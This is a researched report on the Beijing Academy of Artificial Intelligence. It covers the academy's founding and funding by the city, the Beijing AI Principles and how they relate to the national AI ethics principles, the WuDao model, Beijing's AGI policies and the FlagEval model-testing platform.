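# The Beijing municipal government and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

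## What is BAAI, and why did the city of Beijing found it?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as Zhiyuan (智源), is a non-profit research institute in Beijing. The city's science commission and the government of Haidian district launched it in November 2018 with the backing of the national science ministry. They wanted it to pursue basic AI research and get universities and companies to work on that research together. BAAI has since produced the Beijing AI Principles, a voluntary code published in 2019, and WuDao, a very large AI model. It has held a research conference in the city since 2019.

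BAAI does not make rules, but officials may have taken ideas from it. The evidence for this varies widely in strength. Some official documents name BAAI, other policies only resemble its work, and some claims of influence have no documents to support them.

### The public bodies around BAAI

The Ministry of Science and Technology, the national body involved, runs the state's large research programmes, including one for "new generation" AI, and backs the cities that host national AI pilot zones.

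Within the city government, BAAI's main partner is the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the science commission), which plans and pays for research. A different department, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the economy and IT bureau), handles industry. The science commission's 2026 budget statement, *北京市科学技术委员会2026年度部门预算信息公开*, sets out how they divide the work. The commission organises research and technical innovation and leads on moving results out of the laboratory, while the bureau plans industries, promotes the uptake of products and helps companies grow. The commission is also responsible for setting up, managing and serving "new-type R&D institutions", the class of research body to which BAAI belongs. BAAI therefore began on the research side of the city government, although much of AI policy falls to the industrial side.

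Haidian district holds Beijing's leading universities and many of its AI companies. Its government has its own subsidies, premises and policies for attracting talent.

### The founding

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published it in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wanted China to be a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the plan called for local clusters of AI industry. Such plans set a direction and leave ministries and local governments to work out the concrete steps, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020).

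Beijing responded on 14 November 2018, at the opening of an international technology transfer convention. The ministry and the city announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, a municipal programme for AI research, and BAAI, the body that would carry it out. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, reported for Peking University that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, witnessed the founding. Xu Qiang, the head of the science commission, also attended. Huang Tiejun, who led Peking University's computer science department, became BAAI's first dean.

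The academic partners were Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The industry partners were Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan-Dianping and the computer vision company Megvii.

Xu gave the plan four tasks, in DigiChina's account:

1. Build an open-source platform for AI in Beijing, with public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure behind it.
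2. Set up a high-level joint laboratory to work on basic questions, ethical ones among them, and to promote home-grown innovation.
3. Find, gather and train elite AI researchers.
4. Make Beijing a global hub, through cooperation between companies and universities and through international AI summits.

The idea that ethics was part of BAAI's plan from the first day deserves some caution, because it rests on DigiChina's version of Xu's remarks. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), published the day after the launch, reports that Xu spoke of an open service platform, joint laboratories, training, cooperation between universities and industry, and academic exchange, but it does not mention ethics. The news site Huanqiu (2019) printed a very similar list of goals the following April, also without ethics. BAAI did soon open an ethics centre, which released the Beijing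 AI Principles in May 2019.

Officially, the city founded BAAI to advance science. The Beijing Municipal Government wrote in 2021 that BAAI existed to support scientists working on the most fundamental problems in AI, in areas nobody had yet explored. DigiChina's analysts thought it was also meant to address weaknesses in Chinese AI. China was short of top researchers, had no widely used machine-learning framework of its own, and had only limited discussion of AI ethics and technical standards. BAAI's four tasks match these weaknesses fairly well.

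A second initiative followed within months. On 20 February 2019 the science commission announced the country's first national pilot zone for AI, in Beijing. Xinhua's *Beijing launches pilot zone for AI development* (2019) described platforms for AI applications that the authorities could learn from when considering new policies and regulations. This was the closest thing in BAAI's first months to a formal way for AI practice to inform city policy. DigiChina linked the zone to the Zhiyuan Action Plan, but Xinhua's report does not describe any role for BAAI.

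### A new-type R&D institution

Beijing had created two similar institutes, one for brain research and one for quantum information, before it founded BAAI. By May 2026 the city had ten new-type R&D institutions, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). The city gives them stable long-term support and more say over their research directions and spending. It judges them against milestones over long cycles.

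BAAI is governed by trial measures that the city issued in 2018 to support "world-class" institutions of its type (document 京政字〔2018〕1号). In an October 2019 speech about BAAI's first year, covered by Huanqiu in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), Huang said BAAI had followed these measures in trying new ways of organising research, giving targeted support to key people while leaving the rights of existing universities and companies intact.

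The ministry's national guidance came a year after the city's measures and describes the model in more detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it as *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*. The ministry defines a new-type R&D institution as an independent legal entity with several kinds of investor, flexible employment and management closer to a company's than to a state laboratory's. Such an institution may register as a "private non-enterprise unit", roughly a non-profit outside the state system, or as a public institution, the usual form of Chinese universities and hospitals. Beijing's brain institute is a public institution, according to the official profile *Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing* (2021). Neither Deng nor Xinhua specified BAAI's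 legal form when they reported its founding.

The guidance limits an institution's independence by making its organiser responsible for it and allowing its founder to dissolve it. The board should in principle include funders, outside experts and representatives of the institution. According to the fuller text from CSET, the board picks the president and reviews the budget, salaries and yearly work plans, while the head of the institution takes full responsibility for research and daily management. A city department that funds such an institute can therefore influence it through the board without issuing orders.

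BAAI's own structure looks much like this. By October 2019, Zhang Hongjiang led its council, Huang was its dean, and seven scientists sat on its academic advisory committee. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua chaired the committee, whose members included Michael Jordan of Berkeley and the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft.

Freedom in spending is the part of the model that affects researchers most directly. An ordinary Chinese research grant has a budget divided into headings. In April 2019 BAAI said it would try lump-sum funding instead and let scientists make decisions about technical direction, people and money. Six months later, the Beijing Municipal People's Government's *Policies and Measures for Deepening the Reform* (2019) started a lump-sum pilot for basic research at selected universities, institutes and hospitals. Project leaders there could spend as the work required, subject to a "negative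 list" of restrictions. The city also promised fewer inspections and generally exempted projects of under three years from midway checks. It would excuse researchers who had worked diligently on exploratory projects but chosen the wrong technical route. Some senior staff on major strategic tasks could receive negotiated salaries outside the normal pay ceiling.

BAAI thus tried lump-sum funding before the city's wider pilot. The order of events alone does not show that the city copied BAAI, and the article on lump-sum funding does not mention BAAI.

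### What the city and the district paid

The best official figure for BAAI's early funding comes from Zhang Guanglian, a deputy head of the science commission. At an event on 17 April 2019, he put the commission's support for 2018 and 2019 at 340 million yuan in total, then about 50 million US dollars. He added that Haidian had provided office space and help with talent policies.

A full annual budget for BAAI is harder to find. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京市科学技术委员会2020年度部门决算信息* puts the commission's spending at about 5.26 billion yuan in 2020 and 4.79 billion in 2019, but its explanatory text has no separate entry for BAAI. Even if the whole 340 million yuan had fallen in 2019, it would have made up only about 7 per cent of the commission's spending that year. The commission's 2026 budget is 10.3 billion yuan, and its text lists greater support for new-type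 R&D institutions among the reasons for the increase, but again gives no figure for BAAI.

Haidian soon offered money as well as premises. Article 6 of the Haidian District People's Government's *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which took effect on 17 May 2019, commits the district to launching a 2 billion yuan fund with BAAI for AI scientists who want to start companies. Article 1 offers up to 200 million yuan, decided case by case, to teams and institutions that make major breakthroughs. New-type R&D institutions are eligible, but the article does not single any out.

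An official policy document mentioned BAAI by name about six months after its founding. The document establishes a financial partnership but contains nothing about whether BAAI helped write the other fourteen articles.

### The Zhiyuan Scholars

The Zhiyuan Scholars programme, which Huang presented at the April 2019 event, is the clearest example of how BAAI turned public money into research. It had places for chief scientists, research project managers, established researchers and young scientists. Xinhua reported in *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) that BAAI would support 100 people each year until 2021 and pay each more than 500,000 yuan a year.

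At full size, the programme would have cost at least 150 million yuan a year for 300 scholars at 500,000 yuan each. DigiChina describes discretionary research money and data on top of that stipend. The science commission's support was 340 million yuan over two years, or an average of 170 million a year. At that rate, the stipends alone would have used nearly all of it.

BAAI recruited scholars more slowly than planned. Huang counted 69 at the end of October 2019, against a target of 100 for the year. Stipends for those 69 would total at least 34.5 million yuan a year. DigiChina counted 65 in January 2020, perhaps because it relied on published announcements. Of these, 47 were established experts and 18 were rising ones, and only four worked in the private sector. In 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government reported a staff of more than 260, including 94 part-time scholars. That is far below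 the planned 300 scholars, though the count may leave out people whose support had ended.

Most of the part-time scholars kept their posts at universities and institutes, and BAAI paid for their work there. Huang said they could choose any AI project except topics on a list that BAAI did not publish. That list is separate from the city's negative list, which covers spending. Outsiders cannot tell whether BAAI's list excluded a handful of sensitive applications or something broader, so they cannot tell how free the scholars were to choose.

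### The joint laboratories and Jeffrey Ding's doubt

BAAI also set up joint laboratories with companies early on. It opened the first with Megvii at the same April event, to work on model design and image perception. By October it had a second, with the online retailer JD, to work on dialogue systems that operate across different media. Unusually, results produced with a laboratory's money and resources would belong entirely to the host organisation that did the work, with no share for BAAI.

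The Megvii laboratory's first product was Objects365, a collection of images for training and testing software that finds objects in pictures. People had drawn boxes around everyday objects and labelled each with one of 365 categories. The first release had more than 600,000 images and 10 million boxes, and Megvii's chief scientist, Sun Jian, planned to expand it to 2 million images and 24 million boxes within three years. BAAI presented Objects365 as the largest dataset of its kind in the world.

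Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford who ran ChinAI, a newsletter of translations on Chinese AI, questioned BAAI's role in Objects365 in *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). He pointed out that the paper introducing Objects365 came from Megvii, whose chief scientist was the supervising author. The paper acknowledged support from BAAI, but also from a national and a Beijing research programme that were both already well established. BAAI may have added some money or some power to coordinate, but Ding's "cynical take" was that its contribution was public relations, a way to "let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things". He also wondered why Megvii and JD would not simply work with Tsinghua or another university.

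Ding limited the criticism to leading-edge technical research and excluded BAAI's work on ethics and safety. By contrast, he could see what Peng Cheng Lab, a government-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, added by offering researchers the use of a large computing cluster.

One reasonable defense of BAAI is that it was built to convene people and pay for their work. DigiChina summed up the strategy as providing space and money and letting the experts do the rest, within certain limits on topics. An institute that leaves its scholars at their universities and gives all the results to its partners will seldom be the lead author of a paper, so the authorship of the Objects365 paper is weak evidence against BAAI. Ding's question about the laboratories is harder to answer. Showing that BAAI made a difference would require evidence that Megvii would otherwise not have built the dataset, or would have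 kept it private, and neither BAAI nor the city offered any in 2019. The city's later totals don't settle the question either. By 2021 the city credited BAAI with having "assisted in" more than 1,470 papers, which could mean anything from leading a project to paying part of a professor's stipend.

DigiChina found no specific goals for the Zhiyuan Action Plan and no major public document attached to it, and concluded that it would be hard to tell whether the approach had worked. The 2017 national plan, by contrast, had dates and target sizes for the AI industry. In 2021 the city reported that BAAI aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade and to help make Beijing one of the top three cities for AI by 2028, but it did not say which rankings would be used.

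## What do the Beijing AI Principles say, and did they shape later rules?

The fifteen Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 are the best-known product of BAAI's work on ethics and safety, which Jeffrey Ding left out of his criticism.

### Who wrote and signed them

The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation who works on brain-inspired AI. He also ran BAAI's Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety. According to DigiChina, the centre's job was to explore principles for ethics and safety and find concrete ways to apply them. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, describes Zeng in a profile as founding director of the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development, which is probably a later name for the same centre.

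The fullest record of the release is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng also directs that centre, so this is partly his own account. It credits him with leading the drafting and BAAI with leading the release. The endorsers it names are Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology news, also listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. But Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the three companies only as members of the alliance, which is a weaker commitment than signing in their own names.

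Zeng's centre and Xinhua date the release of the Beijing AI Principles to 25 May 2019, while TechNode gives 28 May. The earlier date must be right for the release itself, because Xinhua reported it on 26 May. The text probably went online on 28 May.

The Beijing city government did not publish the Principles, although Xinhua's headline named "Beijing" as the publisher. No city body is among the named endorsers, and there is no sign that one adopted the text later. TechNode guessed from the science ministry's backing of BAAI that the ministry had "very likely" approved the text. The Haidian District People's Government had issued fifteen AI measures eight days before the release. They offered up to 3 million yuan to organisations that write approved AI standards, but included no article on ethics.

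### The fifteen principles

The drafters presented the Principles as "an initiative", with no legal force. Seven of them cover research and development:

- Do Good: AI should benefit society, humanity and the environment.
- For Humanity: AI should serve human values and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. Nobody should use it against people.
- Be Responsible: researchers and developers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and take concrete action to reduce them.
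- Control Risks: developers should keep making AI systems more reliable and easier to control.
- Be Ethical: they should make systems as fair as possible, and more transparent, predictable and open to audit.
- Be Diverse and Inclusive: AI should benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom its makers might otherwise overlook.
- Open and Share: open platforms should prevent monopolies over data and spread the benefits across regions and industries.

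Control Risks is the most important principle for safety. It covers data security, the safety of the AI system itself, and the safety of its surroundings once it is in use. Zeng's later slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, described the planning software behind Chinese food delivery. When some riders made a trip faster, the software made the faster time the standard for everyone, and slower riders lost money. Riders who tried to keep up could die in traffic. Streets are part of a delivery system's surroundings, so under Control Risks the company ought to reduce the danger. But the principle doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must change the software or switch it off, and it doesn't specify who would decide.

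The next three principles concern use. Under Use Wisely and Properly, users should know enough about a system to operate it as designed and avoid misusing it. Under Education and Training, people affected by AI should be able to get help adapting to it, emotionally as well as technically. Under Informed-consent, people should understand and agree to a system's effects on their rights, and "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" should exist for "unexpected circumstances".

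Suppose a company trains face-recognition software on its customers' photographs, and one customer later wants hers back. Under the Beijing AI Principles, the company should have told her beforehand how the system might affect her, and it should have a "reasonable" procedure for withdrawal in unexpected circumstances. Her change of mind may not count as an unexpected circumstance. A "reasonable" procedure could mean deleting the photograph, which leaves the trained model unchanged, or retraining the model without it, which costs far more. A passer-by in the background of the picture is not a user, and the revocation clause protects only "users' own rights and interests".

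The last five principles are about governance and rarely specify who should act. Optimizing Employment calls for caution about applications that could have a huge effect on jobs, and for experiments with new kinds of work that combine people and AI. Under Adaptation and Moderation, rules should change as AI develops, without holding back its proper use. Subdivision and Implementation concerns more detailed guidelines for particular fields.

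The principle on international competition, Harmony and Cooperation, recommends cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to cope with AI through a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta, relayed Zeng's explanation that the phrase comes from the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together instead of competing. The drafters did not define a malicious race, which is a serious gap because developers can cut corners on safety just to keep up with rivals, without any malice. It is also unclear whether a national target, such as the State Council's goal for 2030, would be compatible with the principle.

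The Long-term Planning principle deals with AI that did not yet exist. It encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a wide range of tasks, or AGI), and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It also recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. It does not call for a limit on such systems or a test they must pass before anyone builds them.

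Even so, this was unusual in a document from a state-backed institute. TechNode thought the Principles had more substance than the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released on 22 May, partly because they mentioned AGI and superintelligence. Gal went further and called the long-term outlook unique among global principles, which is too strong because OpenAI had published a charter about AGI in April 2018. Zeng has kept up his interest in the subject, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed parts of an interview with him on why safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence.

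### The national principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, just over three weeks after BAAI released its principles, a committee under the science ministry published eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, which apply to the whole country. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, described them as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then.

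New America's *Translation* (2019) lists the committee's seven members along with the text. Zeng and Huang Tiejun held senior posts at BAAI. Huang was its dean, though the list gives his affiliation as Peking University. Two more, Yin Qi of Megvii and Zhou Bowen of JD, came from the companies behind BAAI's joint laboratories. The Carnegie Council names Zeng as one of the main drafters.

The two texts have a good deal in common, at least in English translation, but they differ on several points that matter for safety.

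| Subject | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | National principles, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolies | Open platforms to avoid "data/platform monopolies" | Avoid "data and platform monopolies" |
| Withdrawing data | "Reasonable" mechanisms for unexpected circumstances | Better mechanisms for permission and withdrawal, without that condition |
| Future AI | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |
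| International rivalry | Cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Cooperation, with no mention of a race |
| Jobs | Caution about applications with huge effects | No mention |
| Law | No explicit duty to obey it | Strict compliance, and no use of AI for illegal activities |

The committee kept the concern about long-term risk but dropped the names of the technologies. An English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses "higher level of AI" at the same point. It then ends with the hope that AI "will always be beneficial for human society", which is very close to the last line of BAAI's text but omits "nature". Zeng seems to have been satisfied with the clause. In remarks that the China Economic Review reported, he noted the principles' attention to the long-term development of AI and their proposal for forecasting research.

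BAAI's text may have shaped the national one, since it came out first, some of the same people were involved and the phrasing is similar, but the drafting dates make this less clear. According to lecture slides hosted by TU Wien, a university in Vienna, the national committee's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, was appointed in February 2019 and the committee first met on 26 March, two months before BAAI's release. The science minister said in May that the committee was already drafting principles. Zeng could therefore have carried ideas from the committee to BAAI as easily as from BAAI to the committee.

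The committee also had other sources. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) reported that it went through rounds of consultation and took suggestions from the public. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. Gal saw considerable similarity between the national principles and two earlier Chinese documents, the Beijing AI Principles and a draft pledge from an industry alliance under a different ministry. The national text does not mention BAAI. Only early drafts, minutes or a statement from a committee member could show where each phrase came from, and none of these is public. The Beijing principles probably influenced the national ones, since many of the same people worked on both, but nobody has documented it.

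The national principles also had a clearer route into city policy than BAAI's did. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) quoted one person who expected the new pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai to find concrete ways to apply the national principles. If they did, ideas from BAAI's text may have reached the city through the ministry.

Later rules have a documented connection to the national principles but not to BAAI's. In September 2021 the same committee issued its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one stated aim of the 25 articles was to implement the Governance Principles in detail. However, the norms contain no method of enforcement and no penalties, according to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

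Binding procedures came later, when the national industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them. Organisations that work on AI must set up ethics committees, which normally have 30 days to decide on a project and can later suspend it. The legal bases named in the measures are a national science law, a 2022 set of opinions on science ethics and general review measures from 2023. The reviewers' criteria, such as fairness, controllability and privacy, resemble the Beijing AI Principles, but no more than they resemble most other AI ethics codes.

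### Criticism and the guidelines that followed

Critics in 2019 complained mainly that the Principles were vague and that nobody could enforce them. TechNode called them "yet another list of feel-good sentiments" and wanted technical detail on how to build systems that follow the stated values. The survey *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) made the same criticism about enforcement, but of AI ethics guidelines in general. MERICS and Gal both described the Principles as applied and action-oriented, whereas DigiChina called them "still vague", though a potential map for future regulation. The cases of the delivery riders and the photograph support DigiChina's view, because the Principles identify the right problems but leave the hard decisions to someone else.

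A more serious objection concerns the state's conduct. TechNode thought the drafters had probably acted in good faith, but found the text hard to take seriously while the government was using AI for mass surveillance and to single out ethnic groups. MERICS similarly argued that the gap between principle and practice, common in many countries, was especially wide in China because the Communist Party puts political security above individual rights. Companies that talked about ethics also sold facial recognition to the police.

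The Principles do not exempt the state. A police force that runs a camera network is a user of AI, and the "For Humanity" principle covers the privacy and freedom of the people it films. A citizen could cite the Principles in objecting to such a network but could not use them to stop it. No principle mentions police or government agencies, and the "Informed-consent" principle makes little sense for someone who cannot walk down a street without passing a camera.

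The Subdivision and Implementation principle partly answers the charge of vagueness, since it calls for more specific guidelines. On 14 September 2020, BAAI released one such set, Artificial Intelligence for Children: Beijing Principles, with universities, research institutes and companies. Zeng led this effort too. According to Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children*, he said at the release that broad ethical principles left plenty of room for work on particular fields and groups of people. A working group was to collect cases of good and bad uses of AI for children and offer them to companies and policymakers.

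The nineteen principles for children are more specific. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, children and their guardians should be able to refuse consent, erase data and revoke permission, and not only in unexpected circumstances. Developers should make clear when a child is dealing with a machine and hold products for children to higher standards of reliability and safety.

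The children's principles still leave room for argument. In his slides, Zeng sharply criticizes classroom cameras that read pupils' faces and emotions, which he thought had worsened relations between teachers and students. A school following the principles would need guardians' informed consent for such cameras, and could collect only data that was "legal, proper and necessary". But the document does not mention the cameras, so a school could argue that they were necessary for teaching. It does recommend severe punishment for those who abuse AI to harm children, but that would be up to lawmakers and regulators. The fifteen listed endorsers include Xiaomi, Megvii and the tutoring company TAL, but again no part of the city government.

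## What did BAAI's models and tools contribute to Beijing's AI strategy?

The city mainly used WuDao, BAAI's best-known model, as proof of its lead in AI. Two later tools fit the city's plans more closely: FlagEval, which tests models, and FlagOS, which lets them run on different makes of chip. The city now names FlagOS in its plans, and its science commission has chosen dozens of projects under a programme to speed up the tool's development.

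### WuDao

BAAI unveiled WuDao 2.0, a model that worked with text and images, in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model people usually compared it with, had 175 billion.

The tenfold difference in parameters is a poor measure of how the two models compare, because GPT-3 is dense and WuDao 2.0 was sparse. A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. WuDao 2.0 contained many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing network sent each piece of text to only a few of them. For example, a sparse model with 100 experts of 10 billion parameters each has a trillion parameters. If the router picks two experts for each word, the word passes through only 20 billion parameters, and the model needs roughly as much calculation per word as a dense model of that size. The other experts still let the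 model store more knowledge, but there is no fixed rate for converting a sparse count into a dense one. Google researchers had also published a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the Switch Transformer, five months before WuDao 2.0.

In 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government presented WuDao as China's first homegrown trillion-parameter model. The city's economy and IT bureau covered it in a February 2023 white paper on Beijing's AI industry. According to Economic Daily's *北京加快建设人工智能创新策源地* (2023), WuDao 2.0 was the largest model in the world and powered Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" who could write poems and songs. The claim about size was out of date by then, since Alibaba researchers had described a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters in 2021. The same article calls Baidu's Wenxin, with 260 billion parameters, the world's largest "single" Chinese-language model. The two claims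 are compatible only if sparse and dense models are counted separately. The article also cites both models as evidence of Beijing's computing power, which parameter counts do not measure.

The city next favoured companies. Economic Daily reported that in 2023 Beijing would support leading firms in building models to rival ChatGPT, while new-type R&D institutions would work with companies and universities on core technology.

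Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led WuDao, had helped found the model developer Zhipu out of Tsinghua in 2019, before WuDao began. Another Tsinghua researcher, Liu Zhiyuan, worked on CPM, a Chinese language model that the university and BAAI released in 2020. He later co-founded ModelBest, which makes small models called MiniCPM. BAAI brought these researchers together to work on large models before most Chinese companies were interested in them. But the researchers also had the support of Tsinghua's laboratories and students, so it is hard to say how much BAAI contributed to their companies' later success.

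### The two policies of May 2023

In late April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to general AI and its risks. Fynn Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted such systems. About a month later, on 30 May, the city of Beijing announced a three-year plan for AI (the 2023–2025 Plan) and measures to promote artificial general intelligence (the 2023 AGI Measures) at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023).

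The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft of the plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, is much more detailed than the official English version of the final text. It lists the city's weaknesses as too little original innovation, core technologies controlled by others, a shortage of top talent and scattered commercial uses. BAAI was supposed to help with the first three, but after more than four years the city still counted them as problems. Under the draft, Beijing was to have an early form of AGI and a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025. The final plan kept the 300 billion yuan target, according to Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023).

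The 21 measures, which the Beijing Municipal Government has published in abridged English, fall into five groups:

- **Computing power:** pool capacity from cloud companies, build two public computing centres and manage the different clouds through one platform.
- **Data:** assemble high-quality Chinese text for training and set up a service through which many people can label data.
- **Models:** pay for work on algorithms, data tools, model testing, software for AI chips, and new routes to AGI such as robots and brain-inspired systems.
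- **Applications:** try the technology in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management.
- **Supervision:** test lighter forms of regulation, help companies through the state's security checks, protect data and train people in research ethics.

Companies played a large part in carrying this out. The city enlisted 39 partners, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. Heide adds that Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre were to pool and subsidise computing power, giving priority to teams in the city.

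Neither official English text names BAAI. The draft plan has one direct link to it, in item 13, which promises to continue the Zhiyuan Scholars programme and two other talent schemes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023) shortens that item to a few general lines that mention no schemes, so it is unclear from the English whether the final Chinese plan kept the reference. The draft treats BAAI as a channel for supporting researchers and does not credit it with any of the plan's ideas.

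Other parts of the draft suit BAAI, though they do not mention it. New-type R&D institutions would receive continued support for work on general-purpose agents and scientific computing, and leading scientists would advise the city on strategy and new technology. BAAI's scholars were obvious candidates for that role, but the draft does not specify who the advisers would be or whether officials would have to consider their advice.

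#### The safety clauses

Item 3 of the draft, on "trustworthy AI", promises research on making AI systems stable, explainable, fair and safe, and a graded system for testing them. Item 16 adds training in ethics review and has experts recheck the reviews of high-risk research. These aims overlap with the Beijing AI Principles, but the draft ties its ethics work to Beijing's duties as a national AI pilot zone, which suggests that the aims came from the science ministry.

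The supervision clauses have a narrower purpose than their wording suggests. Item 15 calls for safety assessments of online services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and for companies to file their algorithms with the authorities. The assessment requirement would cover a chatbot that spread political rumours, but might not cover a model that gave dangerously wrong medical advice to one patient at a time.

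Heide found two further ideas in the city's policies that matter more for AI safety. One was research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means making a model do what people intend. The other, which best fits BAAI, was for independent, non-profit third parties to create tests for models. The official English version of the measures contains neither phrase and mentions only benchmarks, testing tools and open platforms for automated evaluation.

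The city treated intent alignment as a research topic and set no standard that a model had to meet before release. Its next plan, for spreading AI through other industries, went a little further. The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (translated by CSET, 2024) includes "ethical alignment evaluations in real-world scenarios" and backs a platform on which "authoritative institutions" would monitor the risks of large models. Most tasks in the plan have a responsible department listed beside them, but this one has none, and BAAI does not appear in the text.

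The AI+ plan aimed mainly to get businesses to use AI. It offered up to 50 million yuan for a major project and up to 100 million yuan a year in vouchers for companies that bought access to models. BAAI has since moved in the same direction. In June 2026 it launched four AI agents, one of which it built with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital to read magnetic resonance scans of the heart. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, said that the agent's diagnoses were as accurate as those of the hospital's top specialists and that it could bring their skill to smaller hospitals, according to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026). This agent closely matches what the city asked for in medicine, but so does much other medical AI.

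### FlagEval

BAAI unveiled FlagEval in June 2023, within weeks of the AGI Measures. A testing platform takes months to build, so BAAI must have begun before the city published its clause on non-profit testers. The drafters may have had BAAI in mind, or the city and BAAI may both have been responding to the surge in new models, but no public document shows which.

*FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of FlagEval that tests models working with images and video. An evaluation server holds the questions and scoring rules, and a separate program, the model runner, fetches each question, puts it to the model and sends back the answer for scoring. This separation lets a tester add a new model without rewriting the tests, and it prevents conflicts between the software a model needs and the software that scores its answers.

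BAAI used public tests and two of its own to score models that interpret images on five abilities: general knowledge, mathematics, reading charts, visual perception and reading text. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro came first, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B second. Some models ranked differently in English and Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had an average rank of 4.2 in English and 13.5 in Chinese. These models are now old, but the gap shows why a Chinese city might want its own tests. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents BAAI's companion site, which lets people compare two models' answers side by side. The site is aimed at Chinese users, and its results differ from those of the better-known LM Arena.

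Three people scored each picture from the image generators on realism, beauty, safety and how well it matched the request. He and colleagues then compared these scores with automatic ones and found a correlation of 0.76 for matching the request (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.59 for beauty. Automated testing, which the AGI Measures promote, would therefore have ranked some models differently from human judges.

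This part of FlagEval is a weak test of safety. All nine image generators in the published comparison scored above 92 out of 100 for safety, and two scored 100, so the measure hardly separated them. None of the five abilities tested in image-reading models concerns safety. A company could score very well on these tests without showing that its model follows people's intentions when those conflict with a goal it has been given.

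The "third party" label is also imprecise, because BAAI builds models itself and ByteDance, whose image generator came second, was one of BAAI's founding partners. The results show no sign of favouritism, since Tencent's generator finished ahead of ByteDance's. The acknowledgements list a national research grant but no city money. FlagEval has tested hundreds of multimodal models, but there is no public evidence that the city has used its scores to approve a model or award a subsidy.

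FlagEval's clearest outside use is in Europe. On 27 March 2026 BAAI and the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source group, agreed to develop PanEval, a version for European users. In Associated Press of Pakistan's *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe*, the foundation's head of AI, Michael Berns, describes the changes as more European languages, control over data, and alignment with the EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI. No European regulator has promised to accept the results. The agreement does suit a newer aim in the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, its digital economy plan for 2026–2030, which calls for countries to recognise one another's standards for AI ethics and model testing.

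### FlagOS and domestic chips

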